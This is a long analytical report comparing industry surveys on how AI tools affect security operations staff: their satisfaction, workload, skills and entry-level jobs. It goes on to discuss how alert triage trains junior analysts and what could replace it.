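Swimlane sells AI for security operations. When it launched Swimlane AI SOC, it quoted its chief executive, Cody Cornell, as saying the product would let analysts "stop chasing alerts and start focusing on adversaries, resilience and strategy". The September survey then found staff spending less time on repetitive work and more on strategy, which is nearly the same benefit Swimlane had advertised.

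A sponsor can influence a survey without tampering with the answers, because it chooses the questions, the possible answers and the results to promote. If respondents pick the two biggest effects of AI from a mostly positive list, the results will be mostly positive. A satisfaction question will give a higher figure if it has three grades of improvement and only one of decline. AAPOR asks survey firms to publish the full text of their questions and answer options so that readers can check for such problems. It also says that nobody should use a survey for selling, and a vendor's survey about its own kind of product comes close to doing so, even when the research is careful.

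Swimlane's interest as sponsor is a reason to doubt the exact size of the positive figures more than the comparison between the 92% and the 91%. A question worded to invite positive answers would raise both figures, and Swimlane had little to gain from making them equal. Comparisons can still be unreliable, though. Langer cites several studies in which two answers were related differently in opt-in samples than in random ones.

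### Experience, ability and forecasts

The survey's figures also differ in how much the respondents could know about what they were asked. An analyst might say "I enjoy my shifts more than I did", "I would notice if the AI got a case wrong", and "Beginners will soon need more experience to get hired". These statements are very different as evidence, even though all three can appear as percentages in the same chart.

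Nobody knows better than analysts whether they enjoy their work, but they may misremember how they felt before the AI tools arrived, or credit AI for an improvement that came from a new manager or a pay rise. They may also be enjoying the tools' novelty, and because Swimlane questioned people only once, the survey can't show whether the improvement will last. Answers about time saved are slightly weaker evidence, because few people time their own work. A SOC could check those answers against the times recorded in its ticket system.

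The 92% who were confident they could spot the AI's mistakes were rating their own ability. To measure that ability, a researcher would have to give analysts cases in which some of the AI's conclusions were wrong and count how many of those errors the analysts caught. Experiments on AI-assisted work do this, and their results are much stronger evidence of ability than self-reported confidence.

The 47% who expect a steeper path are forecasting other people's careers, which is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. They all work at organizations that use AI and may assume that every other employer will adopt it too.

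### Reasons to take the survey seriously

Despite these weaknesses, the survey is useful. Five hundred people is a respectable number for a small profession, and they are better placed than most commentators to say how AI has changed their work. Several findings are also inconvenient for Swimlane, which sells AI. A quarter of respondents said the technology was limiting their skills, and over-reliance was the most common worry. Practitioners were less enthusiastic than leaders, and very large firms, which are attractive customers, reported fewer big gains. Swimlane also published a caveat about comparing leaders with practitioners, though its April release left this out, and advised employers not to treat satisfaction as a sign of skill growth.

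Bad news is usually more believable when it comes from a sponsor that would benefit from good news, but some of the bad news here is useful to Swimlane too. Concern about over-reliance helps sell tools that show their reasoning, and a report about threatened careers gets more press coverage than one about faster triage. Still, it is hard to see what the company gains from telling customers that a quarter of staff feel held back. The true share among practitioners at AI-using organizations may well be higher, if leaders make up most of the sample and are as positive about skills as they are about everything else.

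AI has probably improved job satisfaction for a majority of the people who still work at AI-using organizations, even if the survey's sample was skewed. If only half of all staff at these organizations were more satisfied, they would have to be about seven times as likely as everyone else to take part for the survey to reach 88% (88 / 12 ≈ 7.3). Enthusiasts may be keener to answer questions about AI, but a difference that large is unlikely. The true share could still be lower than 88%, perhaps 70% or 75%.

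The 47% figure is much less certain. A true share of 35% would show up as 47% if people who expect a steeper path were only 1.6 times as likely to take part as the rest. A true share of 60% would also show up as 47% if they were about 40% less likely to take part. Differences of that size are common in online surveys, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to well over half of staff.

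## What other surveys of security staff and employers found

Swimlane was one of many organizations that surveyed security staff about AI in 2025 and 2026, and some of the headline results appear to conflict. One widely reported survey found that 16% of employers had cut security staff because of AI, while another put the share at 56%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions and respondents.

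### Who answered

The largest survey is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), the annual workforce study of a membership association that also sells professional certifications. In July and August 2025, 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces answered it online. Only 28% had built AI tools into their operations, so the sample, unlike Swimlane's, includes many people with little or no AI at work. A smaller survey, ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), asked 856 professionals directly about entry-level jobs in May 2026. ISC2 says these respondents use AI in their own roles.

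Employers' views come mainly from *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), which the SANS Institute produced with its certification arm, GIAC. Of its 947 respondents, 72% led or managed security teams, 16% worked in human resources or training, and 12% did both. They are better placed to describe whom their organizations hire than what a shift in the SOC is like.

Security vendors paid for most of the other surveys. Sapio Research surveyed 1,813 security professionals for *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), a report from Tines, which sells workflow automation. Half were leaders and half were practitioners, and all worked at organizations with at least 250 employees. Abnormal AI, which sells email security, surveyed nearly 500 security leaders and SOC analysts in the United States and Britain in 2025, which makes its survey the closest match to Swimlane's. CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense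 Report* (2026) covers 1,200 professionals in 17 countries.

Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) uses Omdia's survey of 500 people to describe strong confidence among "frontline SOC teams". But 41% of the respondents were security chiefs and 40% managed security operations, according to Rapid7. Threat hunters and incident responders made up 3%, or about 15 people. The finding that executives worry 1.6 times as much as their teams compares executives with operational managers, so it provides little evidence about analysts. Samples with few frontline staff are common. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), only 8% of 1,540 respondents were operators, analysts or incident responders.

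The security vendor Barracuda published a survey in October 2026. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the survey's main question but not the number of respondents or how Barracuda found them, so its results deserve less weight than those of the other surveys.

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) is an analysis based mainly on job advertisements rather than a survey. It comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Coker (2026) also covered it as an analysis in August, in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*. The report's quotations come from a webinar with seven practitioners, which the consortium calls "a bounded panel, not a survey". Its survey figures come from separate Cisco research among 8,000 security leaders.

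| Sponsor | Who answered | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, workforce study | 16,029 security staff and decision-makers worldwide | July–August 2025 | Satisfaction with current job; security layoffs at the employer in the past year | 68% satisfied; 24% report layoffs |
| ISC2, AI survey | 856 professionals who use AI at work | May 2026 | Effect of AI on the need for entry-level posts in the past year | 56% reduced; 12% increased |
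| SANS and GIAC | 947 security leaders and HR staff | Published March 2026 | Main effects of AI on the security team (up to three) | 49% less manual analysis; 16% fewer staff |
| Tines | 1,813 leaders and practitioners | Published 2026 | Will AI create new opportunities in security? Has the team's workload changed? | 86% optimistic; 81% report more work |
| Abnormal AI | Nearly 500 leaders and SOC analysts, US and UK | 2025 | Leaders: plans to cut staff. Analysts: effect of AI on job satisfaction | 96% have no such plans; 75% more satisfied |
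| Rapid7 (Omdia) | 500 people, 81% of them executives or managers | February–March 2026 | Does AI enhance or replace analysts? Worry about over-reliance | 92% enhance; 41% worried |
| CyberEdge Group | 1,200 IT security professionals | Published April 2026 | Could AI cost security staff their jobs? | About 80% believe it may |
| Barracuda, reported by Pogorelec | Not stated | Published October 2026 | Has AI affected security headcount at all? | 56% report reductions |
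| Cisco | 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets | May 2026 | Skills hardest to find in entry-level candidates (up to three) | 49% experience with AI agents; 48% technical depth |

### The SANS figures and their denominators

SANS publicized three figures that seem to describe the job market for beginners (16%, 32% and 4%), but none of them is the share of employers that have cut junior jobs.

SANS's press release *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) states that 16% of organizations "report actual headcount reduction". The survey question asked for AI's biggest effects on the security team and allowed up to three answers, so 16% is the share that placed a smaller headcount among the top three. An employer that cut one of its six analysts, but thought time savings, automated workflows and new duties mattered more, would not be counted. The share with any reduction could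 therefore be considerably higher. One graph in the SANS report gives 18% for this answer, so "about one in six" is precise enough.

For a newcomer, the 16% means few employers see staff cuts as a leading effect of AI, but the figure doesn't separate junior posts from senior ones. SANS also found that AI had affected the size or structure of 74% of teams. That question measured only how large the effect was, so teams that grew because of AI would count too.

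The 32% is harder to interpret because SANS describes it in two ways. In the text, SANS writes that SOC and security analysts "lead reductions" at 32%, among organizations that reported changes to roles. But it titled the graph "Roles Where AI Is Changing Task Composition", which describes changes in tasks rather than job cuts.

It is also unclear which organizations answered this question. It apparently wasn't limited to those with changed roles, since 39% chose "none". If every organization answered, 32% of all organizations named SOC analysts, or about half of the 61% that named any role (32 / 61 ≈ 0.52). If only the 74% that reported some effect on their teams answered, the share of all organizations that named SOC analysts would be about 24% (0.32 × 0.74).

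On either reading, AI is changing SOC analysts' work at somewhere between a quarter and a third of these employers. A newcomer's first job will probably involve less manual triage than it would have three years ago. The figure doesn't show that a third of employers have cut analysts, and it is even weaker evidence that they have cut beginners, because the category covers every analyst from tier 1 to tier 3. Respondents could also name several roles, and 18% named security architects and managers, who are rarely new to the field. The title of SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), which covered the talk where SANS executives presented the results, goes well beyond what the survey measured.

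The 4% comes from a question about which level of post is hardest to fill. Respondents chose one answer: 27% named experts, 23% mid-level staff, 22% senior staff, 6% juniors with two to five years' experience, and 4% people with less than two years. Another 18% found all levels equally difficult. SANS at one point describes the 4% as the share that have difficulty filling entry-level posts, but employers that named another level may also have that difficulty.

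Jobs that employers fill easily are usually harder for applicants to get, because many people want them. SANS's figures on hiring times fit this. For entry-level posts, 63% of organizations took less than three months from advertisement to hire, while for senior posts 55% took six months or more. Only 7% said they hadn't hired at entry level, so most have taken on beginners at some point, but SANS did not publish how many they hired or how recently.

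*State of Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), from ISACA, an association for IT governance and security professionals, found slower hiring than the SANS survey. In ISACA's survey, 38% said it took three to six months to fill an entry-level post, compared with 20% in the SANS survey, and 39% said the same of other posts. The surveys differ in year and membership, and a long wait may reflect slow approval as much as a lack of candidates. Still, ISACA's result is a reason not to assume that entry-level posts fill quickly everywhere.

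Employers can also have many applicants and be unhappy with most of them. In the SANS survey, 42% named unqualified candidates among their main hiring problems. Cisco asked security leaders which skills were hardest to find, and they most often chose hands-on experience with AI agents, closely followed by technical depth (48%) and human skills such as communication (45%). The consortium concludes that leaders report a "widespread inability" to find suitable beginners, but the answers don't support that, because even a leader who finds good candidates easily could have chosen a skill that was hardest to find.

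Together, the figures suggest that many people are competing for entry-level security jobs and that employers are asking more of applicants. This is close to the most common discouraging answer in Swimlane's survey, which was higher requirements for entry-level roles.

### Satisfaction, workload and stress

Only two of these surveys covered whether AI had made the job better, and in both, most respondents said it had. In Abnormal AI's survey, 75% of analysts said AI tools were already improving their satisfaction, compared with 88% of Swimlane's whole sample. Seniority may explain some of the difference, since Abnormal AI's figure covers analysts alone and most of Swimlane's respondents were probably leaders. The surveys were also about a year apart, and the tools improved in that time.

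Both sponsors sell AI to SOCs, so the figures may be too high. Abnormal AI also reports that 100% of its nearly 500 respondents named AI in the SOC as their top business objective. That many people don't all name the same priority unless the question or the selection of respondents made other answers unlikely, so the rest of the survey is harder to trust.

ISC2, which has no AI product to sell, asked about job satisfaction without mentioning AI. In 2025, 68% of respondents were satisfied with their job, up from 66% in 2024 but below the roughly 70% of 2023. The two-point rise looks small if 75% to 88% of the people who work with AI are pleased with it.

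The results are compatible, though. If 28% of staff have AI tools and 80% of those enjoy their work more as a result, that is 22% of the profession. About two-thirds of them were already satisfied, which leaves some 7% of the profession who started out dissatisfied. If a quarter of those become satisfied, the overall satisfaction rate rises by about two points. The one-quarter figure is invented, but the example shows how an improvement that most AI users notice can barely change the satisfaction rate in a survey of everyone.

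Answers to questions about strain were much more negative. In the SANS survey, 61% said stress in their teams had risen over the past two years and 20% said it had fallen. Tines found that 81% of teams had more work than a year earlier and that 76% of respondents experienced burnout at least occasionally, 26% of them frequently. Almost half of ISC2's respondents felt overwhelmed by their workload. *Over Two-Thirds of Security Pros Say Cyber Is Getting Harder* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar mood in a study by ISSA, an association of security professionals.

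The wording of the survey questions matters more here than who sponsored the surveys. Workers can believe that AI has improved their job and also that the job has become more exhausting, because attacks, duties and staff shortages have grown at the same time. Tines has a commercial reason to emphasize overwork, since 92% of its respondents considered a workflow platform of the kind it sells very or extremely valuable. But ISC2 and SANS, which sell training and certification, found similar strain. AI seems to have made parts of the work more pleasant, but not to have made the workload light.

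The surveys agree less about what keeps staff in their jobs. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary of Crowley's survey, reports that purpose and growth ranked above pay for the third year running. Practitioners in Tines' survey put work-life balance first (38%), followed by fair pay (34%) and the feeling that their work has impact (33%). Clear career progression came lower, at 29%, while leaders in the same survey put growth and promotion near the top of their own list. Managers who rely on promotion prospects to keep analysts may be misjudging what matters most to them.

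### Over-reliance and lost skills

None of these surveys measured whether analysts had lost skills, and few included a question about it. None has a close counterpart to Swimlane's finding that AI limits a quarter of respondents in building their skills.

The closest comparison between the surveys is on worry about over-reliance on AI. In Omdia's survey for Rapid7, 41% worried that teams would defer to AI where an experienced analyst would have caught a mistake. In Swimlane's, about one in five chose over-reliance. But Swimlane asked only for respondents' main concern, so someone who worried about over-reliance but worried more about leaked data would not be counted. The two results may therefore reflect the same level of worry. AI users in ISC2's survey were also cautious, and 82% said it was very important to establish when to trust AI output.

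In SANS's much-quoted "skills gap" finding, 60% of organizations said a lack of skills in their current team was a greater problem than an inability to hire enough people, while 40% said the reverse. This isn't evidence that AI tools are eroding anyone's abilities, because the missing skills include those staff never had as well as any they might have lost. AI security was prominent among the skills organizations wanted. The finding also suits SANS commercially, since it sells courses that teach missing skills.

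### Cuts to junior posts

The surveys differ most on jobs. SANS found that 16% of employers named staff cuts as a main effect of AI, Barracuda found that 56% had AI-related reductions, and Abnormal AI found that 96% of leaders planned none.

Differences in wording could explain most of the gap between the SANS and Barracuda results. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so an employer that lost one job out of forty would count. If 56% of employers had made some reduction, and 29% of those considered it one of AI's three main effects, SANS's question would have produced 16% (0.56 × 0.29). Barracuda also published seven months later, in a year when AI agents improved quickly. Without details of Barracuda's sample, nobody can tell whether reductions became more common or the surveys had different mixes of respondents.

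Of the security leaders Abnormal AI surveyed, 96% reported no plans to reduce headcount. A leader with no such plans may still leave a tier 1 post empty when someone resigns, which removes an opening for a beginner. Layoffs also aren't always the security leader's decision. At about the time of Abnormal AI's survey, 24% of ISC2's much larger sample reported cybersecurity layoffs at their employers over the previous year, rising to 32% at organizations with more than 10,000 staff. Those layoffs had many causes, and ISC2 did not ask how many were due to AI.

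Some of these findings suit the surveys' sponsors. A vendor that wants analysts to welcome its AI has reason to publicize that no one plans to replace them. Barracuda sells security products to organizations with stretched teams, so it benefits from reporting that teams are shrinking. It has no obvious interest in reporting that reductions were evenly divided between entry-level and higher-level roles (about 28% of employers each, if every employer gave one answer). That even split contradicts the idea that AI removes only beginners, but the survey counted employers rather than jobs, so it can't show which group lost more.

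ISC2's survey of AI users has the most direct question about entry-level work. In it, 56% said AI had somewhat or significantly reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year. Webinar slides from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, split this into 18% who saw a significant reduction and 38% who saw a modest one. Another 19% saw little or no effect, 12% saw an increase, and 13% didn't know.

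This result is more persuasive because it is awkward for ISC2, which benefits when newcomers join the profession and take its exams. ISC2 tries to soften the finding in its commentary by suggesting that opportunities are "not necessarily narrowing, but perhaps evolving". But the 56% figure reflects respondents' views about need, not actual hiring. An analyst who sees software triage the queue may conclude that the team needs fewer beginners, while the manager, who wants future senior staff, hires the same number as before. The respondents also used AI themselves, and staff at employers without it would probably have seen less change.

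In Swimlane's survey, 10% foresaw fewer chances for juniors to gain experience, while 56% in ISC2's survey thought AI reduces the need for beginners. The gap may partly reflect Swimlane's question format, which apparently allowed only one answer, and 37% chose higher entry requirements. Someone who thinks AI both reduces the need for beginners and raises entry requirements could easily have been counted in ISC2's 56% and Swimlane's 37%.

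### New AI roles

Respondents in almost all the surveys expect AI to create work. In the Tines survey, 86% were optimistic about new opportunities in security, and 73% of ISC2's workforce sample thought AI would create a need for more specialized skills. Optimism differed little by rank in the Tines survey, where 48% of leaders and 45% of practitioners were very optimistic. The gaps between the two groups were far larger in Swimlane's survey.

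CyberEdge Group found that four in five believe they may lose their jobs to AI. This is compatible with the expectation of new jobs because the questions differ, and a person can expect the market to create jobs while fearing the loss of their current one. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 66% would have had to agree with both (86 + 80 − 100). Some of that agreement may come from a tendency to say yes to survey questions.

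In Tines' survey, 65% of people who frequently experienced burnout were very optimistic about AI and new opportunities, compared with 46% of all respondents. They were also more likely to call workflow platforms extremely valuable (68%, compared with 49% overall). Tines suggests that overworked people see most clearly how AI could help. But the same pattern could appear if some people habitually chose the strongest answer available.

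The SANS survey comes closer to counting jobs. It found that 34% of organizations had created or filled a post for an AI security specialist, 32% for an AI security engineer and 30% for an AI governance analyst. It is again unclear what these are percentages of, because SANS describes them as shares of organizations that were adding roles, yet 28% answered "none". Another 36% named "new AI responsibilities" as a main effect of AI, but these may be extra duties for existing staff, such as checking an AI agent's reports.

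Few of these posts sound suitable for someone without experience. The one encouraging result for beginners is that 53% of ISC2's AI users believed AI was creating new types of entry-level role. Since 56% of the same sample said the need for entry-level staff had fallen, at least 9% must have said both. Both may well be true, because a SOC could replace four triage posts with two junior posts that involve checking AI output. In an earlier survey by ISC2 (2025), 44% said their organizations were reconsidering which roles and skills they needed for AI security tools.

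### How much the agreement is worth

Surveys with different sponsors share some findings. In surveys by SANS (a training company), ISC2 (a membership association) and Rapid7 (a vendor of monitoring services), respondents reported that AI saves time on routine analysis and expected people to remain in charge of the work. ISC2's and Barracuda's surveys also found falling demand for traditional junior work, and SANS's figures on changing tasks are consistent with this.

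The vendors that sponsored these surveys sell AI tools, and the training bodies sell courses on how to use them. Both would have struggled to promote a report that found AI had changed very little, so their agreement that roles are changing fast is weak evidence of the pace of change.

The surveys also share methods. Sapio Research ran Tines' survey, Swimlane's in April and Exabeam's in 2025, so some of the same people may have answered more than one. Most of the samples consist mainly of managers. Respondents also read the same trade press, and those who have seen many headlines about disappearing tier 1 jobs may repeat them when a survey asks how AI has changed the profession.

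Most importantly, nearly everyone who answered had a job in security or managed people who did. More surveys of this kind don't correct for the people they all miss. Suppose five surveys each have a random error of two points, and each also overstates satisfaction by ten points because dissatisfied people have left the field. Averaging them reduces the random error to about 0.9 points (2 / √5), but the average is still ten points too high, and the close agreement between the surveys would make it look more reliable than it is.

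This weakens the results on satisfaction more than those on job cuts, because an analyst who has left can't report being unhappy, but the colleagues who stayed can report that the post was cut. They can't easily report a junior post that their employer would have created without AI and never advertised.

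## How routine alert work trains analysts, and what could replace it

An employer that cuts a tier 1 post saves a salary but loses someone who might have become a senior analyst. The SANS Institute reports that its head, James Lyne, warned when presenting its 2026 workforce report that "we won't have seniors and experts later" if too few people learn the basics. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that an industry that hands all its ticket triage and log analysis to AI destroys its own training grounds. Both assume that triage turns beginners into experts, and there are good reasons to think it does so in part.

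### From ordinary cases to judgment

By working through hundreds of alerts, a beginner learns what is normal at one organization, and very little of this is in the playbook. After a few months of login alerts, a junior analyst who sees the manager's account sign in from Monroe and then from Denver might know that the company's VPN often makes people appear to be in Denver, that the sales team travels constantly, and that the finance team hardly ever works at night.

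That knowledge makes exceptions stand out. A finance manager's login from Denver at three in the morning seems wrong to such an analyst before they look anything up. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat this kind of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern stored in memory. Chess masters are thought to know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how they knew. The same may be true of SOC analysts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* found that they often identify true threats correctly but struggle to give accurate, evidence-based reasons.

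Checking an AI agent's report takes the same knowledge. If the agent closes the Denver login alert as a VPN connection, anyone can confirm that the address is on the approved list, but it takes experience to notice what the report leaves out, such as that the login came at an odd hour or that this manager had never used the VPN before.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge made this argument about the people who supervise automated industrial plants. Operators learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it worked. Without practice, they won't understand much classroom theory or remember it for long. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could be true of the 92% of Swimlane's respondents who trusted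 themselves to spot a bad AI recommendation, since many of them presumably learned the job before AI agents arrived.

The comparison with industrial plants is limited because an operator may have only minutes to take over a failing process, while an analyst can usually rerun a search. Bainbridge also thought that nobody could check a computer's decisions in real time if it worked faster and weighed more data than a person can. An agent's report on one login contains perhaps a dozen facts, and a person can look up each of them, so reviewing a few reports an hour is realistic. Reviewing hundreds a shift is much closer to the impossible job that Bainbridge described.

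Bainbridge noted that the problem does not arise where alarms are frequent, because operators get plenty of practice as part of their normal work. Manual triage gives SOC analysts this practice, which they lose when an agent clears the queue.

### What triage teaches well and badly

Experience doesn't always produce good judgment. According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop reliable intuition only if cues in their environment reliably go with particular outcomes and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters largely have both, but stock pickers tend to become confident without either, however long they work.

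Triage gives analysts fairly reliable cues to learn from. A thief using a stolen password often logs in from an unfamiliar device and an unusual location, and opens files that the account's owner never does. But attackers try to look ordinary and change their methods, so some of what an analyst learns goes out of date.

Feedback is the weak point of alert work as training, because analysts often never learn whether an alert they closed was harmless. If a tier 1 analyst escalates a harmless alert, a tier 2 colleague will probably point it out the same day, but an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may not hear about it for months. Analysts who hear only about their needless escalations may simply learn to escalate less.

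Kahneman and Klein call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from its feedback. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the checks spread the disease and the hunches kept coming true. Alert triage is less misleading, but it can reward bad habits for a long time. At the Illinois supercomputing center, about 0.01% of alerts were connected with a successful attack, so an analyst who assumed that none were and closed them all unread would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

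Real attacks are also too rare to practice on. The Illinois center's logs from 2018 to 2022 contain 11 successful attacks, so a junior analyst who stayed for two years would have shared about five with the rest of a nine-person team.

Analysts get much better feedback about normal activity. The user confirms being in Denver, or a colleague admits installing the tool that caused the strange traffic, often within the hour. Triage therefore teaches analysts what is normal at their organization far better than what an attack looks like. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule in most professions. They also warn that people can't easily tell where their skill ends, so an analyst who is excellent at recognizing harmless logins may be just as confident, with less justification, about a rare kind of intrusion.

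This supports part of the case for triage as training. A SOC that stops giving junior analysts routine alerts will lose people who know its network well enough to notice when an AI report doesn't fit it. But triage, as most SOCs have run it, has never reliably taught analysts to catch attackers, and a training program that only reproduced it wouldn't either.

### How juniors pay for their training

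Even an employer that values this training may stop providing it, because beginners take up senior colleagues' time and can leave for a better-paid job once trained. The economist Gary Becker argued that companies therefore underinvest in skills that are useful to their rivals.

Routine work has been the usual way around this. Beginners accept lower pay because they are learning, and the employer gets useful work out of them before they can leave. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, illustrates this bargain with law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year lawyer. A company that monitors other firms' networks does something similar when it charges for alerts that a trainee handles.

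As a hypothetical example, suppose a junior analyst costs $70,000 a year, takes $20,000 of senior staff's time and does triage worth $90,000. The employer breaks even and trains a future senior analyst at no net cost. If AI then does two-thirds of that triage at almost no cost, the junior's remaining work is worth $30,000, and the employer loses $60,000 a year on each trainee. It may still want senior analysts in five years, but its cheapest option is to hire people trained by other employers.

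*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when such careers survive. It compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a floor, which AI raises by doing the simple work, and a ceiling, which it raises by making experts more productive.

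Suppose a SOC junior who can just outperform the AI completes 4 difficult investigations a week and a senior completes 12. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold of about 2.72, so training is worthwhile. If a better AI agent means juniors must complete 6 to add anything, the ratio falls to 2. Seniors would then have to complete more than 16 a week to bring it back above the threshold (6 × 2.72 ≈ 16.3).

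The number *e* follows from the model's assumptions, so SOCs shouldn't plan around it. A senior analyst's output is also hard to measure, since much of its value lies in breaches that never happen. The model is more useful for its general lesson that training is at risk when AI gets better at beginners' work faster than it makes experts more productive.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) finds that training can deteriorate even if every beginner still has a job. In this model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with and later pass it on to their own novices. When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The others work with weaker experts, learn less and become weaker teachers. Some would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future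 skills, which a bank can't inspect or repossess. They can offer only their labor, which is worth less now that machines do some of the routine work.

In Ide's numerical example, machines take over about 29% of novices' tasks. Output is immediately 68% higher, but growth slows from about 30% to 10% per period. By the third period, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. The example discounts the future as if a period lasted ten years, so the losses outweigh the initial gains only after three decades. An employer planning one year or even ten years ahead would therefore automate.

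In SOCs, this would happen if a large bank with excellent senior analysts stopped hiring graduates, who then started at smaller firms with fewer good people to learn from. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which younger software engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. The study supports the claim that it matters whom a beginner works with, but it isn't evidence about AI.

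The result reverses if automation lets top experts run enough extra projects that they take on more novices overall, or if technology creates new tasks that need people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) presents a model with an even more optimistic prediction for the number of junior posts. The model divides work into codified work, which follows known procedures and suits juniors, and work that needs expert judgment. In the model, AI first makes juniors more productive, so firms need fewer of them. As firms turn more of their experts' knowledge into procedures, the share of codified work grows and demand for juniors recovers, while demand for seniors keeps falling.

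Under that model's formula, if 60% of a SOC's work were codified at the start and AI left seniors' productivity unchanged, the SOC would need half as many seniors once 80% of the work was codified. If AI made seniors 50% more productive, the SOC would reach that point at 70%. The formula is a doubtful description of security work, because attackers also study procedures and look for ways around them. Still, the model shows that a shortage of seniors depends on how many SOCs will need, a number that people who warn of a shortage usually treat as fixed.

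### A team that cuts its juniors

A simple example shows how quickly a shortage could develop. Suppose a team has ten seniors and ten juniors. Each year two seniors leave and the team promotes a fifth of its juniors, which is also two people, so the number of seniors stays the same. The team always replaces the juniors it promotes.

Now the team buys an AI agent and keeps only four junior posts. A fifth of four is 0.8, so it promotes 0.8 people a year on average and still loses two. The senior group shrinks by 1.2 a year and falls from ten to four in five years. (The fractions make sense as averages over many such teams.)

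| Years after the cut | Seniors, if two leave each year | Seniors, if a fifth leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The last column differs only in assuming that a fifth of the seniors leave each year, rather than always two, so fewer leave as the group shrinks. The team then has six seniors after five years, and the number slowly approaches four. With two departures every year, no seniors would be left after a little more than eight years. Real teams could keep more seniors than the last column shows if rising pay persuades the remaining ones to stay, or fewer if they leave because they are overworked.

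The promotion rate matters even more. If the team promoted half of its four juniors each year, the two promotions would keep the senior group at ten. But juniors would then spend an average of about two years in the role, compared with about five when a fifth are promoted each year, so the team would need to train them two and a half times as fast. Giving them the senior title sooner would not make up for the three years of experience they would miss.

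The team could instead hire six seniors from outside over the five years, which works for one employer. But if most employers cut junior posts at the same time, they will be competing for seniors while none of them is training replacements. SANS found that senior posts already often take six months or more to fill.

The illustration also assumes that the team still needs ten seniors. If AI lets five seniors do the work of ten, six would be enough. The risk of a shortage is greatest where AI does beginners' work well but seniors' work badly, which is how many people in the field describe today's tools.

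### The case against preserving triage

Critics of the training argument can reasonably reply that much triage teaches very little. At the university SOC, judgment took up only a small part of the time an analyst spent on a ticket. At some companies that monitor customers' networks, tier 1 analysts just follow a set procedure for each type of alert. An analyst learns nothing new from the five-hundredth warning about the same outdated version of Java. In SC Media UK's *SOC Skills*, Martin Riley, the technology chief of the British security company Bridewell, describes triage and evidence gathering as "repetitive, well bounded and evidence driven" and thinks AI really helps with them.

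Ide's main model assumes that every routine task gives a novice equal access to an expert's knowledge, but an extension allows for some tasks that teach nothing. If software takes over only those tasks, a junior loses no useful practice, but the employer still loses the labor it received in return for training.

AI could also give junior analysts more practice at deciding what evidence means. Suppose an alert takes 20 minutes by hand, 2 of which go into that decision. An analyst can then make 24 such decisions in an eight-hour shift. If an agent gathers the evidence and each alert takes 5 minutes, the analyst can make 96 and has more time to think about each one. A team could also give juniors harder cases sooner, with the agent explaining an unfamiliar command or suggesting what to check next. Similarly, Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft Federal sees AI as a way to speed up people's development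 and thinks the real risk is "using AI to automate these growth pathways", according to the SANS report.

All this depends on the junior making the decision. A junior who agrees with a finished report 96 times does not practice judging evidence, and Bainbridge observed that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people build expertise through "productive struggle", meaning sustained work on problems that require them to explain, correct errors and reason under uncertainty. The design of the tool also seems to matter. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school mathematics students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot later did 17% worse on an exam than students who had practiced without AI. Students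 who practiced with a guided tutor did not do worse.

The critics are probably right that nobody needs five years of triage. A beginner may learn most of what is normal at an organization in several months, and triage after that is cheap labor for the employer. But some period of unaided work still looks necessary. The university SOC seems to have agreed, since it opened its AI agent only to analysts whom managers considered experienced. The two researchers who built the agent had also worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts.

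### Simulated incidents

Simulation can give analysts attacks with known answers, which the alert queue lacks. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a system that injects artificial attacks into a working SOC and automatically compares analysts' reports with what happened. In the paper's experiment, 124 master's students worked in pairs as tier 1 analysts on a university department's SOC equipment and filled in a standard report on the attacks they found.

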